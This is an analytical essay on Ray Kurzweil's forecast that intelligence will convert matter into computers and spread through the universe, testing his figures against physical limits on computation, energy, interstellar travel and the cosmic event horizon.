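# Kurzweil's prediction that intelligence will fill the universe

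## What Kurzweil predicted

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who writes about the future of technology. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that intelligence descended from humans will turn the matter around it into computers, spread outward from Earth at or near the speed of light, and eventually fill the universe. He also argued that humans are probably the first to get this far, because astronomers have seen no sign of other civilizations.

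The prediction first appears in the book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), under the heading "Epoch Six: The Universe Wakes Up". Kurzweil wrote that after the Singularity, his name for a coming period of extremely fast technological change, intelligence "will begin to saturate the matter and energy in its midst". He expected it to rearrange that matter and energy to compute as well as physics permits, then spread out from Earth until the "dumb" matter of the universe has become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". He called this "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe" and wrote that how quickly it happens depends on whether the speed of light is a fixed limit.

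Kurzweil uses "saturate" to mean using matter and energy for computation "to an optimal degree", which does not require using every atom. The chapter closes with an imagined conversation in which a character called Molly worries that if she stays biological, she will take up matter that faster minds could use better. Another character, Ray, answers that the whole biosphere makes up less than a millionth of the solar system's matter and energy and is worth keeping.

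Kurzweil counts the intelligence that will fill the universe as human because it grows out of human brains and engineering, even though he expects nearly all of it to be nonbiological by 2100. A reader who doesn't count it as human will take the same forecast to be about humanity's replacement, and physics can't settle which of them is right.

### The Singularity and the six epochs

Kurzweil, whose inventions include the first machine that read print aloud to blind people, began forecasting for a practical reason. In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) explained that he started to model how fast technology moves because an invention has to suit the world of three or four years later, when the inventor finishes it.

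Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that evolution, with technology as its continuation, improves exponentially, and that the rate of improvement itself rises. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described two feedback loops behind this. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies tools that help the next arrive sooner. And as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more money in it, which raises the growth rate further. He argued that when any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, reaches its limits, engineers switch to another and growth continues. His main evidence was a plot of speed per thousand dollars for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. That figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

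He also applies the law to the history of life. In the 2005 chapter he plots major events by how long ago they happened and how long the next one took. On logarithmic scales they fall near a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. To pre-empt the charge that he picked events to fit, he combines fifteen lists of milestones and gets the same trend. I would not rely much on this, because a sceptic can fairly reply that everyone who compiles such a list lives at its recent end and remembers recent events in finer detail, and that pooling the lists does not remove a bias they share. The computer plot is better evidence, since it is based on speeds and prices.

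The Singularity is the period when the acceleration becomes so steep that human life changes irreversibly. Kurzweil dates it to about 2045. It belongs to a history of the universe that he divides into six epochs, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the last to build the next:

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms form after the Big Bang, and their structure carries information.
2. Biology: molecules begin to copy themselves, and DNA keeps a record of evolution's experiments.
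3. Brains: animals take in information through their senses and process it in nervous systems.
4. Technology: humans make devices, from simple tools to computers, that handle information outside the body.
5. The merger of technology and human intelligence: people join their brains to their machines, and the Singularity begins.
6. The universe wakes up: the intelligence that comes out of the merger spreads from Earth to everywhere else.

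The step from the fifth epoch to the sixth follows from the law, if the law holds that far. Computation can grow inward, by getting more out of each gram of matter, or outward, by using more grams. Inward growth eventually reaches a physical limit, after which, Kurzweil argued, a civilisation's intelligence "has no other way to continue to evolve but to expand outwardly". The sixth epoch therefore extends the computer-price curve past the point where the solar system runs out of material, and it relies on the curve's main assumption that somebody will always want more computation.

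### How firmly he holds each part

Kurzweil writes that intelligence will saturate nearby matter and spread outward, and he gives no probability for either. He calls these outcomes "destiny" in the first chapter and "our ultimate fate" in the sixth, where he returns to the subject at length. His one general reservation is that the Singularity will also strengthen people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations, so "its full story has not yet been written".

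Kurzweil is more cautious about whether humanity is alone. Because we have seen no sign of other advanced civilisations, he concludes that they are "likely (although not certain)" not to exist.

Kurzweil calls beating the speed of light "highly speculative" and says that his projections for this century do not assume it. He writes that if he had to bet, he would bet that it is possible and that our descendants will manage it "within the next couple of hundred years", though he again calls this speculation.

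Oddly, Kurzweil qualifies his claim about other civilisations, on which astronomers can gather evidence now, but not his claim about the whole future of the universe. The two chapters also do not quite agree. In chapter 1, "the entire universe" becomes saturated with intelligence whether or not anything can travel faster than light, which affects only how long this takes. In chapter 6, he concedes that if light speed is an absolute barrier, our descendants will be confined to "our light cone", the region that signals from here can reach. The unconditional prediction should therefore be the smaller one, that intelligence fills whatever it can reach.

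### Two timetables

Kurzweil expects intelligence to saturate the universe "well before the end of the twenty-second century" if there is a way around the speed of light, and to take billions of years if there isn't. In both cases, he thinks the exponential growth of computing will reach a limit during the twenty-second century, because the solar system will be full and the matter beyond it will be either hard to reach or used up.

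The long timetable is distance divided by speed, while the short one comes from the falling price of computing. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power a thousand dollars could buy rose from 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> calculations per second (cps) during the twentieth century. He expects the growth rate itself to keep rising, so he projects 10<sup>60</sup> cps per thousand dollars by 2100. A trillion dollars of hardware would then deliver 10<sup>69</sup> cps, which he thinks the solar system can support. The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that all the matter in the universe could perform about 10<sup>90</sup> cps at most, and Kurzweil's projection reaches that limit before 2200.

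This calculation estimates when continuing the trend would require a whole universe. It does not show that anything could have reached the distant galaxies by then. Kurzweil leaves that to the engineering skill of a civilisation trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than ours, so the short timetable depends on that civilisation finding a way around the speed of light.

The forecast also depends on the growth rate continuing to rise, and so far it has not. Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, puts the doubling time for computing per dollar at about sixteen months, whereas in 2005 he put it at about a year and shortening. The sequel reports that a dollar bought some 11,200 times as much computing as when the first book came out. Yearly doubling over the same eighteen years or so would have multiplied the figure by about 260,000. With a steady sixteen-month doubling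 from 2000 onward, a thousand dollars would buy roughly 10<sup>31</sup> cps in 2100 instead of 10<sup>60</sup>, and a trillion dollars would not reach Lloyd's ceiling until about 2320. A delay of a century or so is minor for a forecast on this scale, and even large errors in the growth rate matter little as long as exponential growth continues. Whether it can continue depends more on matter and energy than on prices.

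### Versions from 1999 to 2026

Kurzweil had put forward the core of the idea as a conjecture in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Most people, he wrote, think of intelligence as a bit of froth in a universe whose fate physical forces alone will decide. He thought intelligence would prove stronger than those forces, and that the fate of the universe was therefore "a decision yet to be made". This seems at odds with the word "destiny" in his 2005 book, although he quotes the older passage there with approval. Perhaps he means that intelligence is bound to gain control of the universe but will be free to choose what to do with it.

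The 2001 essay already contains most of the later argument. In its closing pages, Kurzweil wrote that a species that invents computing needs only a few centuries to saturate its surroundings, after which its intelligence expands "at the speed of light or greater" and can "create the Universe it wants". He added that until recently he had shared the common view that many advanced civilisations must exist, but had changed his mind while working out the implications of the law of accelerating returns. Those pages give no date for filling the universe.

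Kurzweil gave dates in November 2002, in the talk that the website Edge published as *The Intelligent Universe*. He said that our intelligence would saturate the solar system sometime in the twenty-second century and, if the speed of light is not a limit, the whole universe within 300 years. He stressed that this last point was a conjecture. His calculation for the 300 years was simpler than the one in the book. He assumed that computing capacity grows at least a thousandfold every decade, so thirty decades multiply it by 10<sup>90</sup>, which is also Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits the universe can hold. Kurzweil called the constant rate conservative. Three years later he assumed a rising rate, which made the date about a century earlier.

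The 2024 sequel keeps the six epochs and the date of about 2045. Kurzweil gives the sixth epoch one sentence, in which our intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium" ("smart matter" in the 2005 book), meaning matter organised to compute at the greatest possible density. He does not mention destiny, the speed of light or a timetable in that sentence, and none of the eight chapters is about the cosmos. He seems to have changed topic rather than retracted the prediction, since he describes the first book as "glimpsing a distant horizon" and the second as covering the last miles before the Singularity.

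In 2025 he still held to the sequence he gave in 2001, local matter first and the rest afterwards, but with looser dates. When the host of a technology podcast asked him when the sixth epoch would come, he placed computronium "beyond 20 years from now", according to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025). He said he was not much concerned about going to other planets yet, because there is plenty on Earth that we can use to make ourselves more intelligent. He expected that to run out "decades from now", and then "we'll want to go to other places". In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he speaks of expansion without mentioning space. "I think the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers," he says, but the frontiers he describes are thoughts that no human could have had a year earlier.

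Others had imagined something similar before Kurzweil. An essay on him in The New York Review of Books traces the vision to the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined that humanity might end by "resolving itself entirely into light", and to the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought matter was evolving towards a single self-aware universe. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation would surround its star with structures to catch the light, and later asked whether life could go on thinking forever in an expanding universe. Frank Tipler, another physicist, argued that life must spread through the whole cosmos and take control of its final collapse. The closest precedent is *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec describes a civilisation spreading outward from the sun and converting lifeless matter into mind. Kurzweil cites Dyson's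 structures and Moravec's books. He added the price curve and the dates he derived from it.

Kurzweil's argument depends on three claims: ordinary matter can be made into computers vastly better than today's, this conversion can spread from star to star at close to the speed of light or faster, and no other civilization has already done it. Each claim could be wrong independently of the others. If the first is wrong, there is little reason to spread to other stars. If the second is wrong, intelligence stays near one star or spreads far more slowly than he expects. If the third is wrong, another civilization has already converted part of the universe.

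## Turning matter into computers

Kurzweil uses a rock to show how much computing matter could do. A one-kilogram rock contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, and he estimates that their interactions amount to 10<sup>42</sup> calculations per second (cps). None of this computation is useful, because the atoms are in no particular order, though he allows the rock one useful calculation per second if somebody drops it to time a fall. A human brain weighs about the same and, by his estimate, does 10<sup>16</sup> cps of useful work, one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of what its atoms could do. Saturation would turn ordinary rock into smart matter, which would do as much of that potential computation as possible.

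### How much a kilogram could compute

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates the most that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do if only the laws of physics limited it. A computer works by moving from one distinguishable state to another, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for each move of πħ/2E, where E is the available energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A machine with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc<sup>2</sup>, or about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which gives 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors slows each one and leaves the total unchanged.

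A computer that used all of that energy would no longer be ordinary matter. Lloyd compared its memory, at about a billion degrees, to a thermonuclear explosion. Kurzweil admits that it would need "careful packaging, to say the least". For a kilogram that stays solid, Lloyd's figure is about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second, because some 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei hold one bit each and each bit changes 10<sup>15</sup> times a second.

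Kurzweil puts this "cold" computer at 10<sup>42</sup> cps, a hundred times higher, because he assumes a hundred bits per atom. As evidence, he cites a University of Oklahoma experiment as having stored 1,024 bits in a molecule with nineteen hydrogen atoms, or about fifty bits per atom. One molecule cannot have held them all, because the nucleus of a hydrogen atom has two spin states, and by Lloyd's counting rule nineteen two-state systems hold nineteen bits. Magnetic-resonance experiments of this kind measure the combined signal of a vast number of molecules, so the 1,024 bits belong to the whole sample. Correcting the mistake lowers Kurzweil's estimate by only a factor of a hundred, which is small on this scale.

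Kurzweil is much bolder about the gap between 10<sup>42</sup> and 10<sup>50</sup> cps per kilogram. He argues that a civilisation at the first figure will be clever enough to reach 10<sup>43</sup>, then 10<sup>44</sup>, and so on until it gets "very close to the ultimate limits". John Walker, the programmer behind the website Fourmilab, describes the expected result in *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* on that site as a blow-off that is "almost instantaneous" by human standards. But the same argument would work equally well for any limit, and he ignores that somewhere between the two figures, engineers have to give up solid matter and control a plasma. Lloyd wrote that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however ingenious the designers become.

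Kurzweil also suggests that the ultimate computer would be a black hole. Lloyd had already calculated that squeezing the kilogram into a black hole would leave its speed unchanged but cut its memory from about 10<sup>31</sup> bits to 4 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Its parts would communicate faster, since each could reach any other in about the time of one operation. The black hole would evaporate in roughly 10<sup>-19</sup> seconds, after at most 10<sup>32</sup> operations.

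### From a kilogram to the solar system

The solar system has a mass of about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilograms, nearly all of it in the sun. Kurzweil multiplies this by 10<sup>50</sup> calculations per second (cps) per kilogram to get an upper bound of about 10<sup>80</sup> cps, which he calls crude. He then supposes that a civilisation uses only 0.05 percent of the mass, or 10<sup>27</sup> kilograms, which yields 10<sup>69</sup> cps with cold computers and 10<sup>77</sup> cps with hot ones.

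A share of 0.05 percent is about half the mass of Jupiter. It is also about six times the mass of all the matter outside the sun that is heavier than hydrogen and helium, which Kurzweil himself puts at 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> kilograms. This heavier matter includes the carbon, silicon and metals that people know how to build with. The builders would have to make computers out of hydrogen and helium, mine the sun for heavier elements, or settle for about a sixth of the 0.05 percent.

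Kurzweil starts with Dyson's design for shells around a star. Dyson imagined living creatures inside the shells, but Kurzweil would fill them with processors and arrange them so that sunlight still reaches the Earth. The computer scientist Robert Bradbury proposed nesting such shells like Russian dolls and called the result a Matrioshka brain. The innermost shell runs on starlight and gives off heat, the next shell runs on that heat, and so on outward.

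Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, worked out two designs in more detail. Zeus is a solid ball of diamond-like carbon with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It has 5 × 10<sup>37</sup> processing nodes and a peak speed of 10<sup>61</sup> cps, and links between the nodes take up more than 99.9 percent of its volume. Uranos is a set of nested shells made from 1 percent of the heavier matter outside the sun, about 10<sup>24</sup> kilograms. It runs at 10<sup>51</sup> cps.

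Dividing speed by mass puts all these figures on one scale:

| Design or limit | cps per kilogram | cps from 10<sup>27</sup> kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Uranos (Sandberg) | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>54</sup> |
| Zeus (Sandberg) | 10<sup>36</sup> | 10<sup>63</sup> |
| Ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10<sup>40</sup> | 10<sup>67</sup> |
| Cold computer (Kurzweil) | 10<sup>42</sup> | 10<sup>69</sup> |
| All mass used as energy (Lloyd) | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>77</sup> |

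Both of Sandberg's designs fall below the density that Kurzweil assumes, Zeus by a factor of a million and Uranos by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>. Sandberg was studying constraints, and the abstract of his paper, which the economist Robin Hanson posted in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* (Hanson, 1999), begins "Physics limits information processing". Kurzweil correctly cites the designs as evidence that engineers have thought about computing on this scale, but his 10<sup>69</sup> comes from the limit for a kilogram, which doesn't allow for wiring, power or cooling.

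### Where the dates come from

The dates come from the price of computing. At the price Kurzweil projects for 2100, 10<sup>60</sup> cps per thousand dollars, a trillion dollars would buy exactly the 10<sup>69</sup> cps of the cold solar system. On the same curve, a thousand dollars would buy 10<sup>42</sup> cps by 2080.

The two prices imply that a thousand dollars will buy one kilogram of perfect cold computer in 2080, at 10<sup>42</sup> cps per kilogram, and 10<sup>18</sup> kilograms in 2100, the mass of an asteroid about a hundred kilometres across. Even with hot computers at 10<sup>50</sup> cps per kilogram, it would have to buy ten million tonnes in 2100. Until computers reach the density limit, the price of computation can fall because manufacturers get more out of each gram. After that, it can fall this far only if matter becomes almost free. Kurzweil answers that computers that build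 copies of themselves can "rapidly convert mass and energy into an intelligent form". Perhaps they can, but a century of data on calculators and chips is no evidence about the future price of matter.

The next figure on the curve is 10<sup>90</sup> cps for the whole universe. Kurzweil credits it to Lloyd, but his note cites the paper on ultimate limits, which has no figure for the universe. The number appears in Lloyd's later paper, *Computational capacity of the universe*, as an amount of memory rather than a speed. Lloyd calculated there that the universe can have performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> operations on 10<sup>90</sup> bits in its whole history. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* gives the same two figures with the same meanings.

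In his 2002 talk, Kurzweil correctly used 10<sup>90</sup> as a number of bits, but in his 2005 book he uses it for both bits and calculations per second (cps). Lloyd's formula for speed, the energy of the universe divided by ħ, gives about 10<sup>102</sup> operations per second, a trillion times more. Kurzweil also multiplies 10<sup>70</sup> cps per solar system by 10<sup>20</sup> stars to get 10<sup>90</sup> cps. He says that this matches Lloyd's independent analysis, but it does so only because he is comparing a speed with an amount of memory.

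The mix-up has little effect on the forecast. Kurzweil allows for up to thirty extra powers of ten and still gets a date before 2200, because his curve is so steep by then. And 10<sup>90</sup> is a reasonable speed for a universe of cold computers. Lloyd's density and age for the universe imply a mass of about 10<sup>51</sup> kilograms, which at his 10<sup>40</sup> operations per kilogram gives 10<sup>91</sup>.

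### Whether the growth can last

In a 2006 review in *Nature*, "When computers take over", the physicist Paul Davies objected that exponential growth never lasts. Rabbits that reach a new continent, for example, multiply until they run out of grass. Critics of Kurzweil's fifteen lists of milestones usually complain that the choices are arbitrary. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who supplied one of the lists, argued that the milestones fit an exponential curve and the first half of an S-shaped curve equally well. An S-shaped curve rises steeply and then levels off. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, divided the number of important innovations per year by the world's population and found that the rate had peaked in 1873. Kurzweil replied that Huebner's list of innovations was arbitrary.

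His reply on computing is stronger. He argues that engineers switch to a new technology when the old one levels off. They have already moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and the price curve stayed smooth through all four changes. He expected flat chips to stop shrinking around 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. He also accepts that there are final limits, but thinks they are so high that they are "not very limiting".

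This answers Davies for the next few decades. Four successful changes of technology are decent evidence that a fifth will come, but much weaker evidence that growth will continue to the physical limit, because each earlier change happened when computers were still far below it. Lloyd, whose estimate of the limit Kurzweil uses, was far less confident that computers would reach it. He called Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". He calculated that computers would take about 250 years to reach the limit if the doubling continued, but he thought it highly unlikely to continue that long.

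Computing has so far become cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. He expected a thousand dollars to buy 10<sup>16</sup> cps, enough for a human brain by his estimate, by around 2020. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Its rated peak is about 3.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at very low precision and about 10<sup>14</sup> at ordinary 32-bit precision. Per thousand dollars, that is about 6 to 200 times less than he predicted, five years after his date. If prices keep halving every sixteen months, the rate in his 2024 book, his prediction will have been roughly eight to fifteen years early. At that rate, a thousand dollars would buy 10<sup>42</sup> cps in about 2150 instead of in 2080, as he expected.

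Exponential growth in computing may not carry over to everything else needed to fill the universe with intelligence. An early review, the blog post *Kurzweil* (2006), questions whether the extrapolations "really extend beyond information technology to our control of the material world". Moving matter takes a minimum amount of energy, which better software cannot reduce. Lifting half of Jupiter's mass out of the planet's gravity would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>36</sup> joules, as much energy as the sun gives off in 140 years. A civilisation that starts around 2080 and relies on sunlight therefore cannot have 10<sup>27</sup> kilograms of computer by 2100, whatever computing costs, though engineers might move the mass faster by fusing Jupiter's own hydrogen.

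### Heat and errors

Dense computers get hot, and Kurzweil relies on reversible computing to deal with this. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer has to give off heat when it erases information, at least kT ln 2 joules per bit, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything, by using steps that it could also run backwards, so in principle computing needs no energy.

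In practice, components make mistakes, and correcting a mistake means erasing a bit. Kurzweil mentions an error rate of one in 10<sup>10</sup> operations, and points out that energy use would still be 10<sup>10</sup> times smaller than for ordinary computing. For a solar system running at 10<sup>69</sup> cps, that error rate is too high, because the machine would have to erase 10<sup>59</sup> bits every second. Even if it could release the heat at three degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, this would take about 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> watts, and the sun produces 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. To run on one sun, the machine could make no more than about one mistake in 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Sandberg assumes a still lower rate for Zeus, which at full speed can erase only one bit for every 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations.

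The cold version is possible in principle if somebody can build extraordinarily reliable parts, but the hot version looks hopeless. Lloyd calculated that his one-kilogram computer, running at full speed, could tolerate about one error in 10<sup>10</sup> operations before it overheated. Getting rid of those errors would take 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, about the sun's entire output. Lloyd took this as a reason to run the machine more slowly. Kurzweil's figure of 10<sup>77</sup> is based on 10<sup>27</sup> kilograms of such computers around a single star.

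### Whether more computation means more intelligence

Kurzweil measures intelligence in brains. At 10<sup>16</sup> cps per brain, he rates Lloyd's hot kilogram as equal to five trillion trillion human civilisations. But his own example of a rock shows that raw calculation is useless without organisation, which in a computer comes from software. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier accused him of expecting the software to appear by magic. Kurzweil replied that engineers would develop it by working out how the brain does things, and that software was improving too. By his estimate, though, programmers' productivity doubles only every six years. Over a century that multiplies it by about 100,000, while he puts the increase in computing power per dollar at a factor of 10<sup>52</sup>.

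AI progress up to late 2026 makes Kurzweil's nearer dates, such as human-level AI by 2029, look much better than they did in 2005. Developers achieved much of it by training large neural networks with more and more computation, without needing a detailed copy of the brain. This progress is little evidence about whether intelligence will fill the universe. The chips that run today's models perform around 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second per kilogram, 27 powers of ten below his cold limit, and nobody knows whether intelligence keeps rising with computation over such a large range.

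Size also limits how fast a computer can think as a single mind. In a blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg noted that a signal needs up to 2R/c seconds to cross a sphere of radius R, where c is the speed of light. In a human brain, signals take at most about a tenth of a second and neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so one part of the brain waits no more than about ten firings to receive a signal from another. Crossing a shell as wide as the Earth's orbit would take nearly seventeen minutes, during which a processor running a billion cycles a second would complete a trillion cycles. Such a shell could hold a huge number of fast minds, but as a single mind it would think slowly. Kurzweil's totals in cps do not distinguish between these two cases.

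### Stronger than cosmology

Kurzweil writes that smart matter still obeys the laws of physics, but understands them so well that it can use their subtlest effects to control other matter and energy. He first says that intelligence would then seem more powerful than physics, then corrects this to "more powerful than cosmology". He expects a civilisation whose matter is saturated with intelligence to manage gravity and the other forces that shape the universe. He complains that cosmologists forecast the next billions of years without considering that intelligent beings might interfere.

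The complaint that forecasts of the universe leave out intelligence is fair. Nobody could predict the Earth's atmosphere in 2026 from geology alone, and if a civilisation ever rearranges stars, forecasts that ignore it will be wrong. But being able to affect the universe is very different from being able to control it, and the limits in this section apply to smart matter too. For example, more intelligence can bring a machine closer to the minimum energy for erasing a bit, but it cannot lower that minimum.

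Other critics have objected to the word "destiny" because it suggests that the universe has a purpose and that evolution is heading towards it, which is a religious or at least teleological idea. Kurzweil's language makes the comparison with religion easy to draw. Philosophy Now's *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* describes his case for our "extraordinary destiny across the Universe" and quotes his remark on a universe that has woken up: "That's about as close to God as I can imagine."

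Kurzweil answers that his view rests on understanding technological trends, not on faith. He does offer a mechanism, in which each stage of evolution builds the tools for the next and no final purpose has to guide the process. That is a good reply to the charge of mysticism, but it does not justify "destiny". A trend continues only while somebody wants what drives it, and Kurzweil is predicting the wants of minds far more capable than ours. In the dialogue that ends his chapter on the cosmos, one character asks what the universe will do once it has woken up. Another, called Charles Darwin, replies that this is like bacteria asking one another what humans will do. If so, Kurzweil cannot know that such minds will want to turn every available star into a computer.

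## Spreading at the speed of light, or faster

Kurzweil expects intelligence to leave the solar system as a swarm of self-replicating nanobots, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A civilisation would launch many trillions of them towards another star. Some would settle on a planet or asteroid there, gather carbon and other elements, and build copies of themselves. Once the copies had formed a colony, the home system would send it more software as a light signal. In another version, the nanobots would carry the software with them, split among billions of machines. The first few to land would build equipment to catch the rest, which would otherwise fly past. They would then piece the software together.

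Critics said that nobody could send people and equipment at nearly the speed of light without crushing them. Kurzweil replies that a ship could accelerate gently, though it might still collide with interstellar matter. His main answer is that no human bodies need to travel, since the civilisation will be nonbiological by then. He concludes that its frontier will move at very nearly the speed of light.

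The astronomer Keith Wiley took a similar view of who would travel. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), he argued that a civilisation of computers could explore and settle in the same trip, since the settlers can ride in the probe. Earlier studies that he cites estimate that filling the galaxy would take 4 million to 300 million years. At Kurzweil's speeds, it would take nearer 100,000 years, plus the time the probes spend copying themselves.

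A machine that copies itself can also copy its mistakes. Carl Sagan and William Newman feared that a mutated probe might multiply like a cancer until it consumed the galaxy. Wiley answered that filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer. The risk therefore seems low for one galaxy, but over several billion galaxies it would equal the combined cancer risk of tens of thousands of people. The probes would need much better error checking than biology has, which Wiley expects engineers to achieve.

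### Launching, shielding and stopping a probe

Anders Sandberg, whose computer designs Kurzweil cites, later worked through the engineering with the philosopher Stuart Armstrong. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assume a 30-gram replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms. They chose this mass partly by comparison with an acorn, which can weigh a gram and grow into an oak. For power, they would take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. This would take about 31 years, starting with one square kilometre of panels and using each batch of collectors to power the mining for the next.

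Fixed machines such as coilguns, which push a projectile along with magnets, would launch the probes, because a rocket spends most of its energy moving its own fuel. Acceleration is again a problem, since a probe would have to withstand about 370,000 times the Earth's gravity to reach 99 percent of light speed along a track as long as the distance from the Earth to the sun. Kurzweil's reply holds up well here, because small things are strong for their weight. Biologists have grown bacteria in a centrifuge at about 400,000 times the Earth's gravity.

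Stopping is harder, and Kurzweil does not explain how his first nanobots would do it. Armstrong and Sandberg give each probe a rocket to stop it. The probe's mass at launch must be the replicator's mass multiplied by exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ u], where v is the cruising speed, c is the speed of light and u is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. They estimate u at 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. Because the required mass grows exponentially, weak fuels are useless at high speed. Stopping 30 grams from 99 percent of light speed with fission would take a rocket almost as massive as Jupiter.

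| Cruising speed | Rocket for stopping | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column shows how long the sun would have to shine to power launching probes to every reachable galaxy, after losses in the collectors and launchers. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would use about 900 to 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still brief on a cosmic scale.

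At 99 percent of light speed, a speck of dust weighing a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg leave their probes unshielded and send 40 to each galaxy, so that at least one should arrive. Because dust is much denser inside galaxies than between them, they concede that launching directly from our sun may not be feasible, and suggest staging posts some thousands of light-years outside the Milky Way.

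Gas is a bigger problem for a machine as small as Kurzweil's. At one atom per cubic centimetre, a typical density for interstellar gas, about ten billion hydrogen atoms would strike a nanobot a micron wide in every light-year of travel, and the nanobot has only one or two hundred billion atoms. Launching trillions of nanobots is a good defence against dust, because some will avoid it, but not against gas, which would hit all of them equally. The nanobots would probably have to travel inside something larger that could repair itself, and slow down for the part of the trip inside a galaxy.

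Kurzweil is right that near-light travel breaks no law of physics and that a civilisation with a star's worth of power could supply the energy. It is much less clear when this could happen. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that self-replicators and suitable AI will arrive within "the next few millennia". That estimate was cautious for AI, but perhaps not for antimatter rockets. NASA's Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft so far, has reached about 0.06 percent of light speed, with help from the sun's gravity. Breakthrough Starshot, announced in 2016, aimed for 20 percent with gram-sized probes, but they would have flown past their target without stopping.

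### Why light speed decides the timetable

Even with perfect probes, growth could not stay exponential. If the frontier moves at light speed, the volume inside it after a time t is (4/3)π(ct)<sup>3</sup>, which doubles each time the radius grows by 26 percent. The next doubling takes about 260 years at a radius of 1,000 light-years, and about 260,000 years at a million light-years. The supply of matter grows more slowly than the volume for much of the way, because the Milky Way is a thin disc and the space between galaxies is nearly empty.

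If the civilisation's computing still had to double every sixteen months after the solar system filled up, as in Kurzweil's 2024 figures, it would need about 33,000 solar systems twenty years later. In that time, light would have reached only a hundred or so stars. Kurzweil expects exponential growth to hit this "wall".

The speed-of-light limit also explains the gap between Kurzweil's two timetables. By his figures, going from a solar system filled with intelligence to a universe filled with it takes about 70 doublings. His price curve would produce those doublings in under a century, but spreading that far at light speed would take billions of years.

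### The cosmic event horizon

Much of the universe is out of reach even given billions of years. The expansion of space is speeding up, so a signal sent towards a distant enough galaxy never arrives. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this limit, called the cosmic event horizon, at 16.5 billion light-years from Earth. Astronomers can in principle see matter that is now 46.4 billion light-years away, because its light set out when the matter was much closer. Volume increases with the cube of distance, so under 5 percent of the galaxies in the observable universe are still within reach.

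The horizon exists because light makes less and less progress as space expands. If a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to today, light that leaves now covers a total distance of c∫dt/a(t), measured at the universe's present scale. According to *On horizons and the cosmic landscape*, a universe that expands forever has an event horizon if and only if this integral stays finite as time goes to infinity. The integral is finite if a(t) grows exponentially, as it eventually does with constant dark energy.

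Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies inside the horizon. A civilisation travelling at light speed would reach half of them within 30 billion years and 99 percent within 100 billion years. If its probes averaged a tenth of light speed, it could reach a thousandth as much matter.

Losing 95 percent of the observable universe would barely change Kurzweil's estimate of how much computing a universe could do, removing little more than one of his ninety powers of ten. But intelligence spreading at light speed could not fill the entire universe. He might answer that an advanced civilisation would control the expansion itself. Its influence would still travel no faster than light, so it could not act on galaxies beyond the horizon to bring them within reach.

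The horizon depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, and specifically on its ratio of pressure to energy density, w. If dark energy is constant, w is −1. Ord explains that a value between −1 and −1/3 would still leave only a finite number of galaxies within reach. Above −1/3 there would be no limit, and below −1 the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

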